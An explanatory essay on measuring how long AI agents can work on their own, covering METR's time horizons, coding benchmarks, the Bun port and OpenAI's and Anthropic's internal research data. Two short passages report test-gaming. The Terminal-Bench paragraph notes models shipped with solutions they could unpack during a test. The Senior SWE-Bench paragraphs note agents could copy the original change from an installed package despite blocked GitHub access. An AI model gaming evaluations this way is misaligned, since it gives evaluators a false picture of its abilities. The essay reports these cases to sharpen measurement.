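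METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended work.

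*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures from the news site The Information. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months. That doubling time fits METR's earlier trend of about four months. A suite with longer tasks can measure such a model's limit better than one with five tasks over 16 hours. The one-week figure still depends on how accurately METR estimated the time people need for the longest tasks.

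Models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on tasks with a checkable answer and still produce nothing useful on a shorter task that has no such answer.

METR has also tried to measure long, open-ended work in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR asked two leading contributors how much work this had taken and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort for each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work,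 or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which would correspond to 16 and 24 hours of human work. But the contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. These hours include that time, whereas METR's usual task lengths leave out failed attempts, so 16 hours here is not equivalent to a 16-hour task in the main suite.

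In the same experiment, METR calculated the budget at which a human would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. The highest such budget was $3,300, or about 22 hours of a person's time at the assumed rate. With larger budgets, people got more improvement for their money than agents did. An agent that competes well with people on a few days' work may therefore fall behind them on a project of several weeks.

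### Coding benchmarks with larger tasks

SWE-bench Pro keeps the format of SWE-bench Verified but requires larger code changes. Scale AI, which made it, says the tasks could take a professional engineer hours to days, though this is a general description rather than a set of measured times. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. If that is right, scores well above 70% are suspect for the same reasons as the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified.

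Terminal-Bench tests agents on work in a command-line terminal. Its contributors invent the tasks and estimate how long an expert would need for them. Henry Ehrenberg, in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), explains that contributors look for tasks that will challenge a recent agent. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing agents, but a short task can be as challenging as a long one. Ehrenberg also says the Terminal-Bench team found cases in which a model came packaged with step-by-step solutions that it could unpack and follow during the test.

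The tasks in Ehrenberg's own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, more closely resemble a senior engineer's work. Its 100 tasks come from pull requests made to 12 software projects in February 2026 or later, after most current models' training data ends. Snorkel AI chose changes by developers who knew the project well. It sometimes combined several pull requests into one task, which SWE-bench's builders never did.

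The instructions are also less detailed. One task is based on a feature that lets Harbor, a tool for running AI tests, carry out a test in several steps. The original developer had to decide how to describe the steps, how to combine their scores and what to do if a step failed to start properly. The agent gets a general description of the desired behaviour and has to make such decisions itself.

Snorkel AI can't write all the tests in advance because correct solutions can differ in details such as folder names. For example, the original solution looks for the steps in a folder called "steps", but "phases" would have worked just as well. A second agent therefore reads each solution and writes tests to fit it, following instructions from an expert. A language model also fails solutions whose code is clearly poor by the project's own standards.

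In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 29.1%. For about half of the tasks, no model produced an acceptable solution, although at least one agent passed the basic behaviour checks on most of these. Broken tasks probably don't explain the low scores, because agents solved all but about five of the tasks when Snorkel AI gave them much more guidance. The agents could apparently write the code once someone had made more of the decisions.

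The agent that writes the benchmark's tests and the models that judge the code can make mistakes, and the same solution might get different results on different days. Snorkel AI blocked access to GitHub to stop agents from looking up the original change, but agents could still install a package that contained the change and copy the code. Half of the tasks are private, so a much higher score on the public half would be a warning sign.

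Snorkel AI selected large changes, but a pull request doesn't record how many hours someone worked on it, so the 29.1% figure can't be converted into a time horizon. It is still evidence that models struggle with larger and vaguer tasks.

GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, evaluates agents in simulated workplaces across 11 fields, including software, finance and law. In one task, an agent has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model scored 12%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* calls these "eight-hour expert tasks", which is misleading because its own table gives eight hours as the default limit on how long an agent may run on each task, not as an estimate of how long an expert would need. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so a job that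 takes an agent eight hours could take a person several days.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Reports of real projects avoid some problems of benchmarks because someone wanted the result. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, described how AI agents had ported it. The port involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with about 50 agent workflows and one engineer supervising.

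No benchmark contains a job of this size. But many agents could work at once during the 11 days, so the elapsed time doesn't show how long any one agent worked without help. If the 50 workflows had run one after another around the clock, each would have lasted about five hours on average. The elapsed time also doesn't show how long people would have needed, since nobody timed a team doing the same port by hand.

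The supervision was also substantial work. An engineer who spent eight hours a day on it would have worked 88 hours over the 11 days. It is impressive that one engineer achieved this much in that time, but it is evidence of how much a person can do with agents. To show that agents could do the job alone, someone would have to give them the same instructions at the start and not intervene until the end.

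A port is also unusually suited to agents. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and developers can run both and compare the results. Much of the work can be divided by file or component. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could do them in parallel. A port is harder to divide because its parts have to work together, but its length still overstates how much an agent must plan and remember.

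Finally, Sumner had reasons to publish a success, because Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025. One successful port shows that such projects can work, but not how often they do, since developers whose ports failed after two weeks are less likely to write about them.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI reported internal data on how often its agents completed many research tasks of different lengths. Over half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour range had needed human intervention, so "successful" often meant that a person and an agent had finished the task together.

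OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for agents working on their own. The first two rows of the next table are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from drawing METR's curve through those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
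| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents became much better at tasks of both lengths. The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, slightly more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months. The 80% estimate is less certain because that horizon lies far below two hours, where the table has no data. Still, the difference shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the chosen level of reliability.

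Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases his criticism of METR's graph on the 80% success level. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His figure for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools.

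Part of this gap comes from differences in whose time the figures describe. Naam notes that an expert may need only a tenth of the time METR's general programmers take. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, that alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Unsolvable tasks also lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If one task in ten can't be done at all, an agent must solve 89% of the others to reach 80%. Naam's figures are good evidence that METR's horizons can't be read as hours of a specialist's normal work, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

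OpenAI estimated both how long people would have needed and how often the agents succeeded, and did not have people repeat the tasks under observation. Its staff also chose which tasks to delegate. They may have kept the hardest work for themselves, which would raise the agents' success rate, or given agents harder work as the models improved, which would understate their progress.

The type of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that required code for running models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring a training run can take hours because the run is slow, even if each check is simple. SWE-bench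 Verified results would have to predict success on a different kind of long task, such as writing code for four hours.

OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. They now do 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher each day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). An agent workday is eight hours of one agent running, so the daily total is about 46 hours per researcher. The total can exceed 24 hours because more than two thirds of the researchers run at least four agents at once. The figure measures how much OpenAI uses its agents rather than how much they accomplish, since an agent that runs for eight hours may do several days' worth of human work or spend the time on an approach that fails.

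METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI had affected research at Anthropic and concluded that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speedup from AI came largely from researchers using models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. These self-reports may be unreliable, because developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

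Outsiders can't check much of the remaining evidence. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a complete report on the speed of research would not show how long an agent can work alone, because a researcher who gives an agent 50 ten-minute jobs a day may get as much help as one who gives it a single job that takes all day.
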